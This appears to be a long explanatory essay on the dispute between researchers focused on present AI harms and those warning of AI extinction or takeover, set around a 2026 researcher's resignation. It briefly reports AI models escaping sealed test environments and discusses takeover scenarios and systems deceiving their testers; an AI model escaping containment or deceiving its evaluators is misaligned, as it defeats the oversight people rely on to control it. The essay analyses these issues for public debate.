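# Near-term harms, existential risk and the charge of complacency in AI ethics

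## What is the disagreement about?

People who study AI's effects on society disagree about which of its dangers should get attention first. Some focus on harm that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, fraud and surveillance, and many of them think talk of human extinction gets in the way of addressing it. Others think more capable systems could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity, and that preventing this requires work now. The argument is more than ten years old. For most of that time it went on among academics and in opinion pages, until one employee's resignation in September 2026 brought it to more than a hundred million people.

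### The dispute of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked in the industry for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and only about four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

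Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives the wording and replies from two of his senior colleagues. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing AI systems, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the week's panic to millions of outsiders discovering that researchers routinely exchange these estimates.

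Support also came from outside the company. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to today's AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was not an unreasonable estimate.

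After the posts, Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that current models are not clever enough to cause extinction, according to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*. But the rate of progress alarmed him. He thought AI might within a year or two take over the research that improves AI, and that the resulting systems could attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons.

The critics answered within days, with different arguments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, was the most generous to Coxon personally, defending him against smears and accepting the posts as good evidence of what staff at the two companies think. But Marcus had never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human, and he argued that a decade of such talk had mainly made the leading AI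 companies richer and more powerful. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, called instead for urgent legislation against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breach of copyright and deepfakes that subvert elections. He repeated the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's suggestion that existential claims make a convenient smokescreen for these problems.

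Other critics went further. The linguist Emily Bender and two co-writers told anxious friends and relatives "no worries" in a reading list, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), and described the evidence for the extinction scenarios as thin or nonexistent. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called the claims overblown and said companies were capturing their regulators. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" and trusted the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with government to contain the harm, which does not suggest that he wants more attention paid to biased algorithms.

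A milder version was circulating by November. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who said that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse. He also feared that nobody would get round to discussing jobs and schools, among other things.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are good witnesses to what people inside two companies believe. Coxon said he left two months before his equity would have vested, which weakens the suspicion that he was trying to raise a share price. But their testimony doesn't establish that the beliefs are correct. Hubinger gave a number in his post without showing how he reached it, and Ball had reason to complain that hardly anyone asked him how.

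Ball also objects to the evidence Coxon gave CNN when asked how extinction might come about. Coxon pointed to an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model escaped a test environment that should have been sealed and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball counters with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. That is a fair account of what went wrong at OpenAI, but it does less to weaken Coxon's main claim, which was about systems that do not exist yet. Fraud is just as bad, and a deepfake does the same harm to an election, whether Hubinger's 10% is far too high or far too low.

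Forlini (2026), a Fortune reporter, observed that the latest doomsday post had left the public anxious and with no idea what to do next, a question both sides had left open.

### The terms

Near-term harms are harms that AI systems already in use are causing or will soon cause. For example, a bank's scoring program might turn down borrowers from one neighbourhood more often than equally reliable borrowers from another.

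An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction through engineered biological weapons, as in Coxon's CNN interview, is the obvious case. The definition would also cover AI systems permanently taking control of the world's institutions, even if most people survived.

Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. A program that beats every chess grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. The standard example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine built to make paperclips and so capable in science, strategy and persuasion that nobody could stop it from using up the world to make them.

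A singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. In the usual picture, it would start with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which do the next round faster. Coxon described this process to Cooper and thought it could begin as early as 2027. People use the word loosely. Bender and her co-host Alex Hanna devoted a podcast episode in August 2026 to mocking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for saying that the singularity was already under way.

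In this report, "long-run risk" means severe risk, including existential risk, from AI systems more capable than today's, even if those systems arrive soon.

### Two communities and their labels

Writers usually divide the people in this debate into "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) distinguishes the two by emphasis. AI ethics deals with issues raised by present-day technology, including bias and its effect on social justice, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy used in training. AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI can compete with humanity for control, and with how to keep such a system's goals compatible with human ones. Häggström, a mathematician who places his own work on the safety side, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson saying in 2022 that he had thought the two names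 were synonyms until a few months earlier, but had since learned that the communities despised each other.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains why the names for the two camps are poor. Concern for people in the distant future is itself a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" cannot describe only one camp. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it picks out. "Near-term" is wrong for bias and discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and it can make those who work on them sound short-sighted, while "long-term" makes the other side sound far-sighted.

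The camps are also less uniform than their labels suggest. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually but rejects the extinction scenario. Mollick takes the possibility of an apocalypse seriously but wants to talk about jobs. Bristow and colleagues also find that both communities want enforceable regulation, distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility, and fear that design flaws built in today will be hard to remove later.

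Still, the hostility is real, though accounts of it differ. Häggström looked for equal hostility on both sides but concluded that calls for the other side to leave the debate come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers have dismissed algorithmic harms as "pet issues", and that people who spent their careers documenting those harms have struggled for funding or suffered professionally for it. The two accounts are compatible, since people can belittle a field without asking it to leave the debate.

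Bristow and colleagues see at least two substantive disagreements between AI safety and AI ethics. The first is about probability. Most people in AI safety think that continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control, while most in AI ethics consider the chance of this negligible or nonexistent in the foreseeable future. The second is about values. Safety research tends to aim at protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research tends to aim at helping those who now carry the heaviest burdens. The two fields could agree on the probability and still disagree about values.

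### Four distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

The most careful attempt to take the vocabulary apart predates ChatGPT. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions of the two terms from the research literature and found that authors were mixing four questions, sometimes within a single definition:

- Capabilities: does the work concern the AI systems of today, or much more advanced ones?
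- Impacts: does it concern effects on society now, or effects much further into the future?
- Certainty: are the effects fairly well understood, or speculative?
- Extremity: does the work take in effects of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

Each of these four questions is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another, so its label depends on which question is meant. One example is a program that predicts where crime will happen from past arrest records and tells police where to patrol. Its capabilities are near-term, since police forces already use such programs. Its impacts run from this week to several decades ahead. Patrols go to the districts with the most recorded arrests and make more arrests there, and those arrests go into the next round of data, so a pattern of unequal policing could outlast the software. Wrongful stops are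 well understood, but any estimate of the effect on inequality in 2060 is guesswork. In scale, the harm ranges from a brief injustice to one person to a lasting injury to a whole class of citizens, which is severe but not existential.

If "near-term" researchers study current systems and their current effects, and "long-term" researchers study advanced systems and their distant effects, then nobody studies the distant effects of current systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried about this gap, and they placed most of their own research in roughly that area because others had neglected it.

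The muddle also makes people argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged Bostrom's case for taking the danger seriously, using a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, and a survey about dates can't settle either question.

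Certainty and extremity differ from the other two in describing motives more than timing. Very large effects are usually the speculative ones, so a researcher who wants certainty and one who wants the highest stakes will choose different problems without either being mistaken. Moral views divide researchers in the same way. Someone who believes in helping the worst off first may choose to work on algorithmic injustice however likely they think extinction is.

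Häggström also proposed dropping the word "long-term", because using it for something that leading experts think may happen this decade "invites confusion". His objection has grown stronger since he made it. As late as 2020 and 2021, he notes, forecasts usually put the decisive breakthrough in AI decades away, and the most respected of them had a median of about thirty years. By 2024 many forecasts were under ten years. Coxon's warning, for example, concerns very advanced capabilities and an extreme, uncertain outcome, but gives a date before 2030. The forecasts may prove wrong, but a reader who hears "long-term risk" and pictures the next century has misunderstood the people warning about it. "Long-run risk" avoids the objection only if it refers to how capable the systems are and leaves the date open.

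### From 2014 to 2026

Ball pointed out in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that nothing in Coxon's message was new. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to give the warning its modern form, and Stephen Hawking and colleagues published warnings in the press. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Etzioni published his survey, and the scholar Kate Crawford urged attention to the problems AI was already causing, in a *New York Times* article and in a *Nature* article with Ryan Calo.

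In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers objected that it put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in which leading scientists and company heads called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards, a *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of doomsday. In July 2026 roughly 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to build the means to slow automated AI development, and Coxon followed in September.

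In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning travelled so much further than the others. Coxon himself attributed it to timing, because several models had recently got out of their test environments. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* repeats this explanation from an interview with *Wired*. The critics' reply has changed much less than the circumstances. In 2016 they could add that superhuman AI was a long way off, but in 2026 the people they were answering were talking about the next few years.

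Someone can accept that near-term harms should come first and still ask whether dismissing long-run risk gives people the false impression that little needs to be done before a singularity. If it does, what should they attend to before then, and how much would that detract from helping the people AI is harming now?

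## What does the charge of complacency say, and does it hold?

### The message from the aliens

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that the world was doing almost nothing to prepare for superhuman AI. Their article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, was prompted by a new Johnny Depp film about such a machine. They warned that dismissing the idea as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge stated the accusation more plainly in the title of its notice about the article, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*.

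They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation sends a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. Nobody would just reply "call us when you get here", they wrote, but people were treating AI in more or less that way, since hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the danger.

The comparison shows why a distant arrival doesn't excuse inaction. If aliens were thirty years away, people would need those thirty years to settle who speaks for humanity and what defences to build, because they couldn't do that in the week of the landing. Not knowing what the aliens want would be reason enough to prepare, whether or not they turned out to be hostile.

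The analogy is weaker on another point, because the aliens in the story are already on their way, whereas superintelligence will arrive only if people build it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat this remark as the shortest version of a common argument that there is no need for alarm because humans will get several chances to stop. But an agreement not to build superintelligence would also take years to negotiate, and countries would have to reach it before anyone built the technology. So Pinker's point changes what the preparation consists of more than when it should start.

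Hawking and his co-authors named autonomous weapons as a near-term concern and economic upheaval as a medium-term one before they discussed machines that improve themselves, so they were not attacking people who work on present harms. They complained that the long-run risk was being neglected, while the complaint in 2026 is that some writers tell the public it isn't worth thinking about.

### The charge in premises

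A version of the charge that accepts the priority of near-term harms goes like this:

1. There is a realistic chance that AI systems more capable than today's will do severe and perhaps existential damage.
2. People need to do some of the work that would reduce this risk before such systems exist, and other serious problems will come up along the way.
3. Writers who publicly dismiss long-run risk give their audience to understand that little needs doing before a singularity.
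4. People who believe that will prepare less than they should.

Conclusion: dismissing long-run risk misleads the public and leaves it worse prepared, even if near-term harms should come first.

A critic can show that a dismissal is misleading without the claim about how people will behave. That claim is needed only for the further conclusion that the public ends up worse prepared, and supporting it would take surveys. The two camps were already arguing about the size of the risk and the timing of the work. The charge adds a claim about communication, which a reader could reject while accepting everything else. The public may be capable of hearing "extinction is far-fetched" without concluding that AI can be left alone.

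The charge is also unlikely to persuade people such as Emily Bender, who find the extinction scenarios unconvincing. They will deny that there is a realistic chance of extinction, and given their view, it isn't misleading for them to say so. The charge has more force against people who are unsure about the risk but write as if they had settled the question.

### Focus, priority and dismissal

Working on one problem doesn't imply an opinion about others. A researcher can spend a career testing face-recognition software on dark-skinned faces without expressing any opinion about superintelligence, just as a cardiologist can treat heart disease without expressing one about malaria.

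Priority means ranking one problem above another. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, is a clear example. It argues that AI might reach or pass human intelligence and might then pose extreme risks, but that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers are short of resources. This ranks long-run risk lower without dismissing it.

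Dismissal means telling people that a problem deserves no serious attention. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson responded to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement by calling existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from "real issues". Sætra and Danaher (2023) collect this and several similar reactions in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*.

The charge of complacency applies only to dismissing a problem, because researchers can focus on one problem or prioritize it without claiming that the other needs no work. It does not apply to a bias researcher merely for choosing to study bias.

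Giving priority to near-term harms can turn into dismissing long-run risk, though, if someone applies the priority strictly enough. Near-term harms will not run out, so if nobody may work on long-run risk until AI systems have stopped discriminating, nobody ever will. Most people who say "first" probably mean only that present harms should get the larger share of money and effort, which leaves a smaller share for long-run risk.

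An organisation can also take a risk seriously without acting to reduce it. Sætra and Danaher borrow a scheme from corporate risk management in which an organisation can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. A company could acknowledge the extinction warning and decide to tolerate the risk for now. I would not call that complacent if the company keeps checking whether the risk has grown.

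### Suggesting something without saying it

Hardly anyone writes that nothing needs to be done before a singularity. If dismissals convey this, they do so indirectly, and philosophers of language have a well-developed account of how people imply things without stating them.

H. P. Grice introduced the word "implicature" for what a speaker means beyond what the words say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work." She hasn't said that she isn't going, but that is what she means, and Alan understands her. This is a conversational implicature because it depends on the conversation. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same words would have meant only that she was going to work. If Barb knows that she'll be at the party, she has misled Alan without lying.

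Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperative, and so is trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. When the literal words fall short of this, listeners look for something else the speaker could mean. His best-known example is a teacher's reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, which says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Both remarks are favourable, but the letter ruins his chances because readers assume that a teacher with anything good to say about his philosophy would have said it.

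A speaker can also cancel an implicature. Barb could have added that she might be able to leave work early, and then Alan would have had no reason to count her out.

Suppose a homeowner asks a surveyor what is wrong with a house. If the surveyor says, "Fix the wiring first," the boiler may or may not also need work. But a surveyor who says, "Stop fretting about the boiler, the real danger is the wiring," suggests that the boiler is fine, and the owner would be right to complain if it turned out to be leaking gas. The surveyor could have cancelled that suggestion by adding, "but get someone to look at the boiler before winter." An electrician who came only to check the wiring suggests nothing about the boiler by not mentioning it.

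"Work on this rather than that" works the same way. It suggests that the other thing can be ignored if the speaker seems to be answering for the whole field, like the surveyor but unlike the electrician. Words such as "real" and "actual" make the suggestion much stronger, because they imply that the other danger is unreal. If a writer asserts outright that the risk is a fantasy, the claim is stated rather than implied, so there is no implicature to cancel and the only remaining question is whether the claim is true.

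Some writers simply don't mention long-run risk. In *Omissive Implicature*, Swanson (2016) argues that leaving something out can imply that the speaker didn't have sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. This implication is weak, because the reason could be lack of space, lack of expertise or an employer's legal concerns. In one of Swanson's examples, a journalist asked a U.S. Steel spokesman about convict labourers buried on a company site. He replied that there were "possibly, quite possibly" convicts there but that he was unable to say that there were. On Swanson's reading, he conceded the point while keeping it deniable. Similarly, a writer who contrasts extinction with "actual risks" can truthfully protest that they never called extinction impossible, but the contrast still implies that extinction isn't an actual risk.

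Grice's account explains how listeners get from "some athletes smoke" to "not all athletes smoke", but the same reasoning would also take them to "not several athletes smoke", which nobody means by the original sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious unsolved difficulty for the account. So a critic can't deduce from "she wrote that bias deserves more attention" that she thinks extinction can be ignored. The critic has to show that people ordinarily take such a sentence that way in that setting.

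Readers can also infer things that a writer didn't imply. If somebody reads an article about deepfakes and decides that superintelligence must be nonsense, the reader has made a bad inference and the writer hasn't misled anyone.

Some critics have a reason for refusing to add "of course, extinction matters too". Sætra and Danaher point out that many people in AI ethics see arguments about risk as political, and think that even discussing a risk favours whoever raised it. A writer who believes that talk of extinction helps AI companies will not want to mention it, even in passing. This position is coherent, but readers can't tell whether such a writer is silent for tactical reasons or has concluded that there is nothing to worry about.

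### Three things a dismissal can tell people

"Little needs doing before a singularity" could rest on any of these beliefs:

- **The risk is negligible.** This is misleading if the chance is large enough to matter, and how large that is depends on the stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of rain is no reason to carry an umbrella, but nobody would board a plane with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing. It is also misleading if the speaker only knows that the arguments so far are poor, since a bad argument for a danger doesn't show that there is no danger.
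- **The risk is real but can wait.** This is misleading if safeguards take longer to put in place than the time that remains once everyone agrees the danger is close.
- **Nothing important lies between today's harms and a singularity.** This is misleading if systems more capable than today's, but well short of superintelligence, will cause serious problems of their own.

If the extinction scenarios are imaginary, a writer who says that the risk is negligible may be doing the public a favour. Sætra and Danaher cite a 1989 article on risk management that warned against both failing to perceive real existential risks and inventing imaginary ones.

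Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave a good example of the belief that the risk can wait. In 2016 he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI that was bringing about their extinction and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, so any safeguard that comes into play only after it exists is a poor one to rely on. That leaves the earlier opportunities, and someone has to take them. (Schmidt has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.)

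The idea that nothing important lies between today's harms and doomsday is different because it would be false even if superintelligence never arrived. The economic upheaval that Hawking and his co-authors expected in the medium term would need preparation even if machines never became as capable as those in the film. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero can therefore still object to the idea. This part of the charge is the easiest to defend but the hardest to attribute to anyone, since people mostly convey the idea by dividing the subject into current harms and extinction and leaving out the medium term.

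### Three texts

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote its ending, where the editors call "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and ask for serious discussion of "actual risks". Price and Connelly think it irresponsible for so influential a journal to dismiss existential risk.

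The editorial's arguments are more modest than that. Swoboda and colleagues summarise two of them. One is that the doomsday narrative encourages nations to race each other, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. The other is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shuts other people out. Both are about the effects of *talking* about extinction. Either could be correct even if the chance of extinction were 20%, and neither is a reason to think the chance is low.

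But the ending contrasts existential risks with actual ones, which readers would ordinarily take to mean that existential risks are not actual. *Nature* is also in the surveyor's position, not the electrician's, because readers expect its editors to speak for science in general. So the editors imply that the risk is negligible without arguing for it. The headline's contrast between tomorrow and today also hints that the risk can wait. A sentence saying that research on controlling advanced systems should continue would have removed most of these implications.

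I don't think the editors convey that nothing important lies between a biased algorithm and a superintelligence. One of their worries about an AI race is that next-generation military systems could lead to catastrophic conflict, a danger that falls between the two, though the headline doesn't mention it.

**AlgorithmWatch's position paper, September 2025.** AlgorithmWatch is a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. Near the beginning of its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. They reject artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive abilities, only as the "sole focus", and they want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". These statements explicitly cancel any implication that AlgorithmWatch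 dismisses long-term risks.

They object to reasoning that treats AGI as inevitable, when it is something people could promote or avoid. This is also a fair objection to the story about the aliens. They also object to multiplying a small probability of extinction by an enormous number of future people until it outweighs every present concern. Neither objection requires the risk to be negligible. They even describe a route to catastrophe in which human rights violations erode democracy, a weakened democracy can't coordinate, and a society that can't coordinate can't deal with existential threats. They clearly think, then, that something important lies between present harms and existential catastrophe.

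Loi and colleagues are less careful in the closing paragraphs, where they write that what is at stake "is not whether humanity survives an abstract future intelligence" but how people govern the systems they are already building. Earlier they refer to "imagined catastrophes tomorrow". Quoted alone, these lines could make the paper look like the *Nature* editorial. In context they read as rhetoric that slightly overstates the paper's position, and the last sentence returns to the need for institutions that can face "whatever future arrives".

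A harsher critic might say that AlgorithmWatch gives up nothing by taking long-term risk seriously, since the work it lists consists of rights impact assessments, research on how people use language models, and investigations into data centres and discrimination. That is true, but it only describes the organisation's focus, which it is entitled to choose, so the charge of complacency fails against this paper.

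In September 2026, **Gary Marcus** told readers that neither they nor Anderson Cooper needed to worry about "that particular scenario", meaning AI killing everyone within about five years, and referred to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Unlike the *Nature* editors, Marcus claims that a risk is negligible and argues for it. He complains that nobody has explained how the killing would happen, and he thinks that machines are not trying to take over now and won't be any time soon.

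If Marcus's reassurance about complete annihilation by 2030 is right, he has misled nobody about that scenario. But the reassurance covers less than an anxious reader might suppose. A permanent AI takeover that leaves most people alive is also an existential risk, and the difficulty of killing everyone does not protect against it. And since Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, a reader could easily decide that the matter can wait, and nothing in the reassurance itself rules out that conclusion.

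However, Marcus is far from complacent about the years in between. His subtitle mentions harms that AI is already causing and "many real risks". He calls the concentration of power in the leading AI companies highly dangerous and thinks that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove one of the worst things humanity has ever done. Less than a month later, he predicted on television that AI would cost lives and called self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Saying that AI is "not going to kill all humans" ordinarily suggests that it might kill some, and that seems to be his view.

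Marcus' case shows a flaw in the charge as people usually put it. He dismisses the extinction scenario but also says that a great deal needs doing now, so his readers have no reason to conclude that little needs doing before a singularity. A critic could still say that he recommends the wrong work, but that is a different complaint, and whether it holds depends on how much of the work on present harms would also protect people from more capable systems.

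Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument that the overlap is nearly complete. According to this argument, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice, which there are good reasons to guard against anyway, so studying takeover scenarios adds little. They reply that guarding against the *relevant* failings may require knowing what the takeover scenarios look like. A regulator who has never considered how a system might deceive its testers won't think to check whether the testers are easy to deceive. I find this a convincing reason to do some work on the scenarios, but not a reason to call Marcus complacent.

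### The mirror charge

Critics of extinction talk make the same complaint about those who engage in it. Sætra and Danaher report that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued that focusing on existential threats implies that "other harms are not happening or are ...".

Riedl's original words were more careful. Speaking to VentureBeat the day after the extinction statement came out in May 2023, he complained that existential threats are "often reported as fact". He said this repetition makes it normal to believe that only dangers to civilisation as a whole matter. His point was about the effect of repeated coverage on audiences, so it didn't require any single warning to imply that belief. He also acknowledged that the people behind the statement accept that one can worry about both kinds of harm, and he saw room for concern about existential risk, although he had yet to find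 the evidence for it highly credible. The shortened version turns his claim about press coverage into a claim about what focusing on one kind of harm implies, which is wrong for the same reason that accusing a bias researcher of complacency is wrong.

The extinction statement didn't mention bias or surveillance. On Swanson's account, readers can infer from that omission only that the drafters didn't have sufficient reason to include them, and wanting to keep the statement to one sentence about extinction would be reason enough to leave them out. Two of the volunteers who had worked on the statement later addressed present harms explicitly. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) rejected the choice between present and future harms as a false dichotomy. They described a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud using AI-generated risk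 profiles and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Their full headline adds that doomsday risks don't mean people shouldn't talk about present harms too, which prominently cancels any suggestion that present harms don't matter. But the article came out more than two months after the statement, and many people who had seen the statement will never have seen the article.

As claims about language, the two charges either both hold or both fail. Anyone who excuses the extinction statement for leaving out bias must also excuse a paper on bias for leaving out extinction. Anyone who thinks the *Nature* editors went too far with "fearmongering" should say the same about safety researchers who called algorithmic harms "pet issues". And if a clarification in *Time* two months later counts in favour of the people who drafted the statement, Marcus' television appearance should count in his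 favour too.

The factual claims behind them are not equally well established. Nobody seriously disputes what happened to the Dutch families, so a person who comes away from extinction warnings thinking that present harms are imaginary is mistaken. Someone who comes away from the *Nature* editorial thinking that extinction is impossible may also be mistaken, but showing this requires an argument about systems that don't exist yet, so Riedl has less to prove. However, wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction could do much more harm. Swoboda and colleagues note that if superintelligence is dangerous at all, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly, whereas a government can correct an unjust benefits system after it has done damage, even if late and badly.

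Extinction warnings can also make people overlook the medium term. People who think everyone may be dead by 2030 may see little point in asking what schools should teach in 2035 or who will own the companies that run most of the economy. Ethan Mollick raised this kind of worry about jobs and schools, and it applies equally to people who talk only about today's harms.

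## Why put near-term harms first?

Several good arguments support ranking near-term harms above long-run risk. Some of them, if they worked, would also show that long-run risk needs no separate attention.

### Known victims, unknown odds

The Dutch benefits scandal had identifiable victims and a cause that somebody could remove. A government that scraps a faulty fraud-detection system can count wrongful accusations before and after to see whether the change helped. Nobody can test a safeguard against superintelligence this way until a superintelligence exists. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered the extinction statement on the day it came out by asking people to concentrate on "the things we can study, understand and control". They meant existing systems, their immediate successors and the institutions around them.

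The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound basis for assigning a probability to extinction from AI.

Most forecasts rest on similar past cases, known as a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

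A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, and no theory covers either.

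Estimates of existential risk from AI rest on personal judgement and differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and strong records in predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to be visible on a graph. The participants had months to argue and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

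Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use forecasters' records on other questions to decide whom to believe, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of everything they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G misreports only one event in a hundred and loses very little score each time.

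If G's floor is ε, here 0.01, F's average advantage is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it is of the order of ε³. These differences are small compared with the effect of luck, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N when scores are averaged over N forecasts. F would therefore need about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to show a reliable lead on the logarithmic score, and about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, on the Brier score.

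This result assumes that F and G answer different questions, so it is less damning than it looks. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart on either score. A test containing only events with a true chance below 1% would need about a thousand. So a patient organiser could identify someone who exaggerates the chance of rare events in general. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions.

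The obvious reply is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one in a million either. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) unintentionally supports this reply. To show that forecasts of AI catastrophe lack evidence, it quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, conceding that there are no actuarial statistics to consult. But in the next sentence Yudkowsky adds that no well-confirmed model allows anyone to put a tiny upper limit on the probability.

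Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two errors differently because they think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. On this view, anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to defend a high estimate of the risk, while opponents of restriction don't have to defend a low one. That is a reasonable demand of someone who wants to ban the release of open models, but it applies much less to funding research on controlling advanced systems, which restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that governments should do something, and they recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

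People can also act sensibly without agreeing on a probability. There is no good reference class for nuclear escalation, because only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but this is hardly a reason to stop planning for it. Jecker and colleagues borrow an equation from hazard analysis in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Preparing for a crisis, for example, lowers vulnerability even if people disagree about the size of the hazard. Forecasters also have more evidence now than the tournament's participants had in 2022. The models that got out of their test environments in 2026 provide some evidence about control, although they are far from a reference class for extinction.

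The weakness of the estimates is therefore a good reason to spend most, but not all, of a limited budget where people can see results.

### When an "if" turns into a "then"

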